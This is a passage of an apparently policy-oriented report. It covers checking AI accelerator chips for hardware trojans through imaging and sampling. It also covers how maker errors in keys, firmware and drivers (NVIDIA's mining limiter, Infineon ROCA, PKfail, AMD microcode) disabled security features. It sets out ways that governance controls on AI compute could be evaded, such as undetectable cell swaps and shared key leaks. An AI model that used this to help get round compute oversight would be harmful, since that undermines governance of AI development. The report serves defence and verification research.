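| All | 3,410,580 | 16 of 16 | 21 of 24 | 517 | 152 |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* rounds the false flags to 500 and lists more than 1.5 million cells, which gives about one false flag per 3,000 cells instead of one per 6,600. The 6,600 figure is based on a larger cell count, which may include filler cells.

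The software detected 92.5% of the changes overall, but the most important result is that it found every added cell and only three of the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. With six replacements, the true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. It found all 30 changes on the three older chips, but that doesn't show it would catch every change. A method that missed one change in 20 would still find all 30 about a fifth of the time.

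Dust and debris caused false flags in 161 cells, about a third of the total. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would improve the results.

The red team edited the files at random positions, and its changes did not form a working trojan. A real trojan might need several changed cells, which would give inspectors more chances to notice it, but an attacker would also choose changes that are hard to see. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) assume that the original design is clean, so their test covers only changes made during manufacturing or transport. It also examines only the layer with the cells, so a change to the wiring above them could go unnoticed.

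### When the attacker picks the change

The three misses at 28 nanometers could have come from poor images or from cells that look alike. To find out which, Dorschel and colleagues, including three members of the original team, reanalyzed the same images in March 2026.

Their method records only where the vias are in the picture. For each type of cell, it lines up 50 examples and keeps the vias that appear in most of them, which removes dust and noise. It then flags a cell if its vias match another type better than the type in the design file. The table compares the two methods on the 24 replaced cells.

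| Process | Found, 2023 method | Found, 2026 method | False flags, 2023 method | False flags, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 changes. False flags fell on two chips and rose on the other two, with the largest increase on the 65-nanometer chip, where bright spots in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons. The perfect detection rate may be optimistic, because the researchers developed the method on the same four chips they tested it on.

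Random changes are also easier to find than the ones a skilled attacker would make. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and found identical via patterns in five pairs at 28 nanometers, one at 40 and one at 90. Both methods mostly failed to tell the cells in these pairs apart. Sharper images of the same kind would not help much, because the cells' visible structure is nearly the same. More specialized imaging could distinguish some of them, but covering a whole chip that way would be expensive.

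In a design study with no manufactured chip, Dorschel and colleagues used a few such changes to disable a small processor's separation between ordinary programs and protected functions. Any program could then read stored keys or get around the secure-boot check. A governance feature that depends on that separation would fail open.

Designers can prevent this before the chip is made. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from the 28-nanometer design, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would stand out because none of the permitted cells looks like it. Excluding cells can't help chips already in use.

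### From test chips to AI accelerators

An accelerator has far more cells than any of the Bochum chips. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Much of the chip is memory, and a cell typically contains between two and a few dozen transistors, so one billion cells is a reasonable illustrative figure. The table applies the measured rates of false flags to a chip of that size.

| Source of the rate | False flags per million cells | False flags in one billion cells |
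|---|---|---|
| 65 nm, 2023 method | 11 | About 11,000 |
| 28 nm, 2026 method (replaced cells only) | 62 | 62,000 |
| All four chips, 2023 method | 152 | 152,000 |
| 28 nm, 2023 method | 245 | 245,000 |
| 65 nm, 2026 method (replaced cells only) | More than 8,700 | More than 8.7 million |

At the original 28-nanometer rate, software that flagged all three cells of a three-cell trojan would also raise 245,000 false flags. One person spending a minute on each flag would need about two working years to check them all, or more than 70 years at the highest rate in the table. These are examples, not predictions, because nobody has published a comparable test on an accelerator.

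Inspecting a second chip could greatly reduce the number of false flags, because dust rarely lands on the same cell on both chips. If all false flags were random, and inspectors kept only the cells flagged on both chips, the number of false flags would fall from 245,000 to about 60. Karadağ and colleagues similarly report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. But some false flags come from cells that look alike, and these would appear on both chips. The method would also miss a real trojan if the attacker had altered only one of the two.

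Detection could be worse on finer processes because their cells may look more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity between cells was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometers. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue because smaller processes need more regular layouts. But they tested only one cell library at 28 nanometers, so the jump could be specific to that library.

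The most relevant recent work at a finer process is about preventing trojans. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a competition in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to make layouts for a 7-nanometer process resistant to trojans while three experts attacked them. Every team's layouts, including highly optimized ones, still had at least some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The competition took place entirely before manufacturing, so it did not test whether inspectors would find the trojans in finished chips.

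Published machine learning methods have not yet solved the problem. Karadağ and colleagues find that software trained to recognize structures in images of one chip often fails on another, because materials, shapes and image quality differ. Researchers rarely publish images of commercial chips, partly for legal reasons, so there is little training data. Progress is also hard to verify, because only 30 of the 187 papers came with published tools or data, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven.

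AI may be more useful for checking designs, which image comparison assumes are trustworthy. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, had language models plan and write security tests for one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. The module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a weakness only if untrusted software can reach the module in a finished chip, and nobody suggests it is a trojan. The study doesn't measure how many trojans such a method would catch.

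### Why trojans have no rate

Engineers can use a defect rate to predict future defects because the causes usually persist from month to month, but a trojan appears only if somebody decides to insert it. If an attacker alters the master pattern the foundry uses to print every chip, all the chips have the trojan, and the rate jumps from zero to one million per million. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* points out that a foundry could also alter only part of a batch, if the attack were worth the cost of a second set of patterns. Taking a few chips apart would then not show that the rest were clean.

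The chance of detecting a trojan depends on how many chips the attacker alters and which ones. If every chip has the trojan, one thorough inspection can expose it. If only 100 chips in a million have it, inspectors who examine ten at random have about a one in 1,000 chance of picking an altered chip, and they might still miss the change. A more careful attacker could alter only one customer's chips, and inspections of other customers' chips would never find them.

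Dividing the number of trojans found by the number of chips inspected would give a misleading rate. A thousand clean chips from last year are evidence about those batches, but the risk in the next batch depends on whether someone has since gained access to the foundry and a reason to use it. Inspections can also change the attacker's behavior. If inspectors always took samples from the same warehouse, an attacker could tamper only with chips stored elsewhere.

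A random sample can still limit how many chips in a particular batch have a visible change, if the foundry cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose. Sampling would work best for licenses, because an attacker would have to alter nearly every chip. It would work worst for limits on linking chips, where a few altered chips might be enough.

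## What would it cost to check that chips were made as designed?

Nobody appears to have published the full cost of checking an AI accelerator against its design, but the costs that can be estimated are high. To have a 95% chance of detecting a change that affects 1% of a fleet, inspectors must examine 299 randomly chosen chips. The inspection destroys the chips, a loss of about $9 million. At published speeds, one electron microscope would need more than three years to image one layer of one accelerator. Most proposals therefore try to reduce how much silicon inspectors have to check.

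### Why inspection is slow and destructive

A chip's transistors lie beneath many layers of wiring. An electron microscope can resolve details a few nanometers wide, but electrons do not travel far into the material, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains. To see the whole structure, inspectors have to remove the layers one by one, which destroys the chip.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even a state with extensive resources probably has no non-destructive way to prove that a leading-edge chip is compliant. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. Taking apart a chip and finding it clean therefore provides only statistical evidence about the chips still in use.

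Inspectors also need a design to compare the chip with. Companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC protect their designs and manufacturing methods as trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect those companies' governments to treat disclosure as an economic and even military risk.

Huang (2023) also points out, in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, that a chip sent to a laboratory for inspection passes through many strangers' hands on its way back, so someone may tamper with it after the inspection and before its owner installs it.

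### How many chips inspectors would need

Suppose a share p of the fleet is bad. A randomly chosen chip is good with probability 1 − p, and n chips are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip set that probability to 5% and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is roughly 3/p. The table also shows the value of the chips destroyed, at $30,000 per H100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, takes that price from a 2023 estimate.

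| Share of chips that are bad | Sample if inspection never misses | Sample if inspection catches half | Chips destroyed, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | $90 million |
| 100 per million | About 30,000 | About 60,000 | $900 million |
| 10 per million | About 300,000 | About 600,000 | $9 billion |

The destroyed hardware would cost $9 per chip in the top row and $9,000 per chip in the bottom row, spread over a fleet of one million chips. These amounts exclude microscopes, laboratories and staff.

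The formula assumes that the fleet is much larger than the sample. If a fleet of one million contains ten bad chips, inspecting about 259,000 is enough, because removing each good chip raises the share of bad ones among the rest. At the same rate of bad chips, a smaller fleet loses a larger share of its chips to inspection. A buyer with 1,000 chips, ten of them bad, would have to destroy about 260.

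The formula also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole fleet. A sample from one factory batch provides no evidence about the others, so inspectors who wanted the same assurance for each of ten batches would need to sample 299 chips from each.

Finally, the formula assumes that the inspection never misses a bad chip. If it catches only a share d of them, p × d replaces p, so an inspection that catches half of the bad chips needs twice the sample. The original Bochum software found only half of the replaced cells on its 28-nanometer chip. This correction works only if the misses are random. If an attacker swaps two cells that look identical under the microscope, the inspection misses the change on every chip, so inspecting more chips doesn't help.

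Reviewing false flags also takes time. If it takes about two working years per accelerator, as the original 28-nanometer rate implies, a sample of 299 would take about 600 working years.

### Time on the microscope

Puschner and colleagues reported how long the electron microscope took to image the one layer they examined on each Bochum chip. The last column gives that time divided by the area.

| Process | Area | Microscope time | Hours per square millimeter |
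|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 16 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 12 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 50 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 37 |

The comparison software then ran for two to five hours per chip. The times did not rise steadily as the process got finer, so microscope settings probably mattered as much as feature size.

The processor die of an H100 covers about 800 square millimeters. At the 28-nanometer speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to image the same single layer. A sample of 299 chips would take one microscope about 1,000 years.

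The true figure for an H100 is probably higher, because its features are smaller and need greater magnification. For a sense of scale, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans* (2015) quotes an estimate that high-quality imaging of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer. Making each pixel a quarter as wide would have that effect, since the same area would then contain 16 times as many pixels.

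More equipment would shorten the wait. Baker and colleagues suggest examining many chips at once and using many electron beams on each. Machines that write the master patterns for chip production already use as many as 260,000 beams. Baker and colleagues also suggest imaging each layer on a separate copy of the chip. With up to 100 layers, one complete picture could use up 100 chips, worth $3 million, and it would miss a change present in only some of the copies.

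IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the RAVEN program to speed up this work, with the goal of imaging and reconstructing every layer of one square centimeter of a 10-nanometer chip in less than 25 days. A tool that just met this goal would need about 200 days for a die the size of an H100's, and about 160 years for a sample of 299 such dies. No public result appears to show a tool that met the goal.

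### X-ray methods

X-rays penetrate much further than electrons, so they can image a chip's interior without removing layers. The sharpest method is ptychography, in which a computer combines many overlapping X-ray patterns into one image. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland improved the method's resolution from 15 nanometers in 2017 to 4 nanometers in 2024, enough to study individual transistors in a modern chip.

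The researchers set the record on a piece less than 5 micrometers wide that they had cut out of a commercial chip. An H100 die has room for about 40 million such pieces. The institute has also imaged a 16-nanometer chip without isolating a sample, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometers.

These methods rely on a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), scanning and reconstructing a piece of chip measuring about 4 by 93 micrometers took 68 hours with the older method and 38 minutes with a neural network that needs far fewer viewing angles. At those speeds, a whole H100 die would take about 15,000 years with the older method and nearly 140 years with the new one.

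The faster method may also work poorly for security inspections. The network makes up for the missing angles with patterns it learned from another part of the same chip. This works well for ordinary circuitry, but a trojan is by definition unusual, and the study did not test whether the network would reproduce one accurately.

Another synchrotron group has sped up the scanning itself. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, recorded flat images at up to 273 square micrometers per second. At that speed, one flat view of an 800-square-millimeter die would take about 34 days. A three-dimensional image needs many views, and the conventional reconstruction in Kang and colleagues' study used 349 views.

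Laboratory instruments are cheaper and more accessible but resolve less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a bench-top machine at NIST, the US standards institute, that imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip in just over ten hours. With an older detector, the same machine had needed about 240 hours. Its resolution was 75 to 80 nanometers, far too coarse to show the transistors in an accelerator. The researchers had also thinned the chip to six layers of wiring before imaging it. They write that the industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging of details below 500 nanometers.

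X-rays are better for examining a suspicious spot than for checking a whole chip. But *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) notes that inspectors often don't know in advance where the problem is. Most laboratory instruments also destroy everything outside the small region they image.

### From the image to the design source

Comparing a chip with its layout, as the Bochum team did, can't reveal a backdoor that the designer included, which matters when a state doesn't trust the designer either.

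Baker and colleagues propose tracing chips back to their design source, the code that describes the circuit's behavior. Inspectors would randomly sample chips, remove and scan their layers, and check that they match the layout the company has disclosed. They would then check that this layout implements the disclosed source, with nothing added.

Inspectors could make this second comparison in two ways. They could reconstruct the circuit from the scanned layout, as companies already do to analyze failures and in intellectual property disputes. Or they could rerun the design software on the source and check whether it produces the same layout. But the software may produce a different layout each time, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

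Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the open research problems, most of which they said in 2025 were receiving little or no work. Even if it were solved, inspectors would still have to check the source for deliberate backdoors. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, could help, but Baker and colleagues describe it as labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so verification probably takes less labor now. Somebody would still have to write a specification that rules out every unwanted behavior.

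Some changes would go undetected by all of these checks. Huang cites a type of trojan that is invisible to electron microscopes, X-ray ptychography and infrared imaging.

### Open roots of trust

Inspectors could save most of the microscope time by examining only the security features. If these were all in one area covering half a percent of an H100-sized die, imaging one layer of that area at the 28-nanometer speed would take about 150 hours, instead of 30,000 for the whole die. Imaging that layer in a sample of 299 chips would take about five microscope-years, or six months with ten microscopes.

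An open design is easier to check because inspectors do not need permission to read it. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped to start, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra publishes the design of a root of trust that companies build into their own data-center chips. Both are far smaller than an accelerator and are more realistic targets for formal verification.

Even if the source is published, inspectors would need the layout, which also contains the foundry's own cell designs, to check the finished chip. They would also have to destroy accelerators to look at the block inside them. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors must confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. That means tracing its connections beyond the block, so the half-percent estimate is a minimum.

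### A separate, simpler chip

A separate security chip avoids the need to destroy accelerators. Petrie's guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, and Harack and colleagues note that inspectors would then not have to trust the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues want the processor to be fully open source, with a supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of all parties.

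Making this chip on an older process would help inspectors. If it covered 10 square millimeters at 28 nanometers and cost $50, imaging one layer would take about 16 days. Imaging that layer in a sample of 299 chips would take 13 microscope-years and destroy $15,000 of hardware, compared with $9 million for 299 H100s. The size and price are illustrative, since nobody has built such a chip.

The main benefit of an older process is more accurate checking. In the Bochum test, the original software found every change on the older chips. But imaging was slower because older cells are larger. The microscope covered about 13,000 cells an hour on the 90-nanometer chip, compared with 41,000 on the 28-nanometer chip.

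Older processes also make slower chips, and the guarantee processor would have to keep up with the accelerator. Baker and colleagues think it is very difficult to intercept a single AI chip's traffic, which runs to terabytes per second. Traffic between servers is easier to intercept, at around 100 gigabytes per second, but it reveals less about what each chip is doing.

### Cheap checks on many chips

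Inspectors can use infrared light to look inside chips without removing them from the circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths just above 1,000 nanometers. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, lit the back of a chip and photographed the circuitry through the silicon. A laboratory instrument that produces similar images costs roughly a million dollars.

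The camera can show the size and position of memory blocks and other large structures, so it could reveal a different chip or a large added circuit. It cannot resolve individual logic gates, because each pixel in one of Huang's images covers 1.7 micrometers, while a gate on a 28-nanometer chip is about 0.8 micrometers tall. Huang suggests pairing the imaging with a self-test that a trojan could fake only by adding enough circuitry to show up in the image. The method needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, and it works best when the design is public.

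Because checking chips with a camera doesn't destroy them, inspectors could check very large samples. If each check took ten minutes, 300,000 checks would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A government could afford that, but the checks would reveal only changes large enough for the camera to see.

### Trusted foundries and mutual inspection

Governments can also control who makes the chips. Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source of hardware that an inspecting state could trust. The program would lower the risk of tampering at the factory without requiring anyone to inspect chips under a microscope, but it would not protect against a backdoor already in the design.

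Using an approved foundry suits a government that buys chips for itself better than an agreement between rivals. Neither China nor the Pentagon would have much reason to trust a foundry that the other had approved. TSMC also makes most advanced AI chips, so moving production to an approved foundry could mean accepting an older manufacturing process.

Rival states could instead inspect the hardware together. For monitoring devices attached to AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, perhaps developed jointly. The monitored state would scan the devices for hidden spying functions, take apart a random sample and oversee manufacturing. The monitoring state would do similar checks to make sure the devices report accurately.

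Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent. The United States used specially developed equipment to confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet facility complied with the treaty, and work on that equipment had begun years before the signing. For advanced chips, the researchers argue that states would need to cooperate during design and manufacturing, because states cannot reliably check a finished chip. No method yet exists for cooperating in this way without exposing trade secrets.

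### Who would pay, and who would disclose what

Each option requires disclosures from different companies or states. The table combines the proposals with the cost estimates above.

| Option | What someone must disclose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging whole accelerators | Designer's full layout, including the foundry's cells | Destroyed accelerators and years of microscope time |
| Tracing the chip to its source | Layout and source code | The same, plus research on an unsolved problem |
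| Open root of trust in the accelerator | Layout of the block and its connections | Destroyed accelerators, but far less imaging |
| Separate guarantee chip | Its complete design, which is public | Developing the chip and adding it to servers |
| Infrared checks | Ideally the floor plan of large structures | Staff time |
| Trusted foundry | Manufacturing details, to the approving government | Secure production, possibly on an older process |
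| Mutual inspection | Designs and access to factories, to a rival state | Inspectors and joint development |

Baker and colleagues argue that disclosure may hurt companies less than it seems to, because thieves have reportedly already stolen large parts of the leading AI chip designs and customers might value the added confidence in a product's security. Neither point is likely to persuade a company that still leads its competitors. Baker and colleagues also mention technology that would let inspectors test a design without seeing it, but it runs on hardware the inspectors would already have to trust.

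No published proposal appears to settle who pays. If a government required sampling as a condition of sale, makers would probably pass the cost on to buyers. For a million-chip fleet at $30,000 a chip, replacing the chips destroyed in testing would add 0.03% to the price if the goal were to detect a problem affecting 1% of chips, 3% if it affected 100 chips per million, and 30% if it affected ten per million. Under a treaty, states would have to agree on who pays for the destroyed chips, since the inspected state would lose hardware even if it had followed every rule.

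Research funding is small compared with these amounts. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, less than half the value of 299 H100s. They list a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

Finding a flaw could cost far more than the inspection. Makers usually can't repair silicon after manufacture, so a government might have to choose between tolerating the flaw and replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

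## What happens when makers get keys, firmware or settings wrong?

One mistake in the keys, firmware or settings that a maker loads into its chips can disable a security feature across a whole product line. Comparing the silicon with its design would not expose most of these mistakes, because the circuits match the design. In three well-documented cases, the feature stopped protecting while the devices kept working: NVIDIA released a driver that lifted its own limit on cryptocurrency mining, Infineon's security chips generated weak keys, and computer makers left test keys in start-up firmware. The errors lasted between about a week and 12 years before anyone reported them. Only Estonia appears to have published how many devices went unrepaired.

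### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a governance feature, because an accelerator maker built it to restrict what buyers did with hardware they owned. In early 2021, Ethereum cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in bulk. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that NVIDIA would limit the mining speed of its new RTX 3060, on sale from February 25, so that more cards would go to gamers. The driver detected mining and halved its speed.

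PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports NVIDIA's assurance that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limit.

The limit lasted less than a month. In March, NVIDIA released driver 470.05, which included code meant for internal use, to developers and testers of early Windows versions. Two hardware news sites tried the driver and found that the card mined at full speed, as Smith (2021) recounts in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. NVIDIA confirmed the mistake and withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it and could keep sharing it.

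The security checks worked as designed. The card accepted only drivers that NVIDIA had signed, and NVIDIA had signed this one. Attestation would probably have missed the error too, because makers issue valid reference values for releases they believe are correct.

The failure was partial because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because some of the other checks for mining still worked.

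NVIDIA repaired only the cards it had not yet shipped. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), cards shipped from mid-May required driver 466.27 or later and would not work with the faulty one. Buyers from the first 11 weeks or so could keep using the faulty driver indefinitely, and miners had a strong incentive to, since each card made a profit of around $5 a day. There appears to be no public count of the cards sold in that period.

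One simple safeguard is for a card to accept only drivers with higher version numbers. Such a card would have treated the faulty driver, 470.05, as more recent than its repair, 466.27. The repair was newer despite its lower number because NVIDIA develops several series of drivers in parallel.

In October 2022 NVIDIA removed the crypto-mining limit from its RTX 30 series. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, a driver update raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million mining calculations a second to more than 103 million. Ethereum had stopped using mining by then, so the change mattered little to the market. But it shows that whoever controls the updates can end a restriction on every card that installs them.

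### Infineon's weak keys

Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplies security chips for identity cards, passports and the TPMs in many computers. From 2012 at the latest, a software library on these chips generated keys so weak that an outsider who knew a chip's public key could work out the secret one without physical access to the chip. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimate that breaking a key of the common 2,048-bit length would cost at most about $40,000. Some of the chips were certified under two major security standards.

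The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon within days and agreed to keep it quiet for eight months. By October they had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more.

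In Estonia, where people use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to nearly 5,000 services, the flaw affected about 800,000 cards. On November 3, 2017 the authorities suspended the certificates of 760,000 of them. Owners could renew a certificate from any computer with a card reader. Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives the result five months later:

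| Estonian cards | Number |
|---|---|
| Renewed by the end of March 2018 | 494,000 |
| Certificates revoked on or before April 1, 2018 | Nearly 300,000 |
| Unrenewed, but used electronically at least once | About 30,000 |

The renewals covered 95% of the cards that people had used electronically in the past year. If owners did nothing, Estonia revoked their cards, which still worked as travel documents but could no longer sign anything. This changed a feature that had failed open into one that failed closed. The authority knew of no abuse of the flaw.

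Estonia could do this because its cards already contained several cryptographic libraries, so they could switch to a different kind of key. The state also already had a system for updating cards remotely, which it had used to replace incorrectly coded certificates. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, even that system was not ready for so many cards at once, and service providers also had to change their own software. Other countries revoked their certificates outright.

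Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria withdrew its affected certificates in June and informed Estonia, but Estonia's information system authority decided that the problem did not affect Estonian cards. The authority changed its mind only after the researchers contacted Estonia at the end of August. A representative of Gemalto, the cards' manufacturer, claimed to have warned Estonia in June, but Estonian agencies dispute this.

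The supply chain caused part of the confusion. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certificates, notes that the memo about the flaw named the company that had built a product around the chip rather than the chip's maker. The study traced references between certificates and found 119 others that cited the vulnerable ones. A regulator whose records listed only the product's brand would have had the same trouble finding affected devices.

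### Test keys in start-up firmware

Secure boot on an ordinary computer depends on a master key, the Platform Key, that determines which other keys the machine trusts. Each computer maker is supposed to create its own. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from an American center that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains that firmware suppliers provide test keys for development and that some of these ended up in finished products. Many of the test keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, but no automatic check stopped makers from shipping them.

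Anyone who has the secret half of such a key can make the computer accept unapproved start-up software, even with secure boot switched on. At least one secret half leaked in 2023. The computer still starts normally, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

Binarly, a firmware security company, discovered the problem and named it PKfail. It scanned tens of thousands of firmware images (complete copies of a device's firmware) and found untrusted keys in more than 10% of them. Candid.Technology reports that 22 such keys affected almost 900 device models, and that the images dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly notified CERT/CC in April 2024 and went public in July, according to *PKfail* (2024), the researchers' conference slides.

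Binarly then let anyone upload firmware for a check. Pagani (2024) reports in *PKfail Two Months Later* that 791 of 10,095 images contained an untrusted key, including some from servers, medical devices and cash machines. That is 7.8% of all images. Pagani gives the rate as 8.5%, which is the ratio of images with an untrusted key to images without one. Neither figure is the share of computers affected, because one image may run on thousands of machines or on a handful, and the people who uploaded images probably suspected a problem.

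Makers have mostly stopped repeating the mistake. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that, by May 2025, Binarly had found no affected device among that year's releases. Fixes for older devices are less certain. Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware no longer had the problem, while Intel replied that it no longer supported the products on the list. In January 2025, CERT/CC still had no confirmed status for nine of the 15 companies it had contacted. Where a fix exists, each owner has to install it, and nobody has published how many did.

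In a related case, Binarly found a certificate labeled as a test key in the management controllers of some Supermicro servers, and in 2025 the two companies were still disputing how well the key was protected. Supermicro said that the key had not leaked and that it protected the key to the same standard as its production keys. Binarly agreed that the key had not leaked but rejected the claim about protection. When Binarly checked again months later, the key was still there.

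### Errors disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In the most serious recent case, AMD disclosed in February 2025 that a faulty signature check in its server processors could let an administrator load microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, that AMD had not approved. This could defeat the isolation that AMD's confidential computing promises to cloud customers. Matrosov and Pagani attribute the flaw to a key that AMD copied from an example in a public US standard. The flaw affected five generations of processors, the oldest from 2017.

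Google's researchers reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD sent the first fixes to computer makers in December. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025) explains that the two companies delayed the announcement until February 3 to give customers time to update. In April, AMD added its newest generation to its list of affected processors. The fix also had to go through each computer maker. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* (2025) includes the server maker's advisory on a related AMD bulletin, dated June 3, more than eight months after Google's report. AMD had received no reports of attacks.

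On recent models, customers can confirm through attestation that a machine has AMD's fix, which they can't do with the fix for PKfail. An outsider could therefore refuse to trust unrepaired machines, or count them.

In October 2025, AMD described an error in its newest processor design, Zen 5 (AMD, 2025). Two forms of an instruction that supplies random numbers returned zero too often while reporting success, so software that used those numbers to make keys could produce predictable keys. The first report went to a public mailing list instead of privately to AMD, so the bug was public before the company had a fix. AMD advised programmers to use a third, unaffected form in the meantime, and scheduled repairs between late October and late December, depending on the product.

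Disclosures about NVIDIA's data-center products have been less dramatic. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23301* lists a firmware misconfiguration in Hopper and Blackwell systems that could allow an unsafe level of debugging access, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23302* lists the same kind of error in another component. Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw in a controller on the newer B300, and NVIDIA has a patch for it. The first two entries give loss of service as the possible result, so the systems would most likely have failed closed. Debugging access still deserves regulators' attention, because the H100 counters that could serve as usage meters are debugging tools.

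### Who installs the repair?

| Case | Time before discovery | How it failed | Remote repair | Devices left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter | About a week | Open | None for cards already sold | Potentially every card from the first 11 weeks |
| Infineon keys | About 5 years | Open, then closed by suspension | Yes, in Estonia | Nearly 300,000 in Estonia, unknown elsewhere |
| PKfail | 12 years | Open | Firmware update, where the maker offers one | Unknown |
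| AMD signature check | About 7 years | Open | Firmware update and restart | Unknown |

Estonia's 95% is a poor guide to how many owners would repair a governance feature, because Estonians wanted their cards to work and the suspension gave them a reason to act. Like the miners who kept NVIDIA's faulty driver, an owner whose usage limit has stopped working gains nothing from the update.

A regulator could copy the suspension by requiring a new license that only repaired chips can obtain. This works only if the licensing function is intact, and it would also hurt compliant owners. If 5% of a million chips missed the deadline, 50,000 would stop working, some because a technician was late or a server maker had not yet released the fix. Data centers have professional staff and would probably meet the deadline more often than the public, but they also avoid restarting machines in the middle of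 a training run.

### Why one shared error can outweigh thousands of defects

Common-cause failures such as the faulty mining driver are much harder to plan for than random defects. Suppose random defects disable a limit in an average of 5,000 chips per million. If the defects are independent, the actual number in a fleet of a million will usually be within about 140 of 5,000, and a regulator can plan for that. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a release that lifts the limit on every chip. This adds an average of 10,000 chips a year, but in most years no such release happens, and over ten years there is roughly a one in ten chance that every chip will lose its limit.

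Shared errors are also more useful to an evader than random defects. An owner of 100,000 chips would have about 500 with random defects and would first need to find them. A shared error would free all 100,000 from the controls at once, which is enough for a very large training run.

Redundancy helps much less against shared errors. Two checks that each miss one faulty chip in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one in 925 if a tenth of each check's misses came from a shared cause. Most of the remaining risk would come from that cause, so making each check better at catching independent faults would barely reduce that risk.

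If the thousands of security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) all relied on the same license key, one leak of that key would unlock them all.

### Keys

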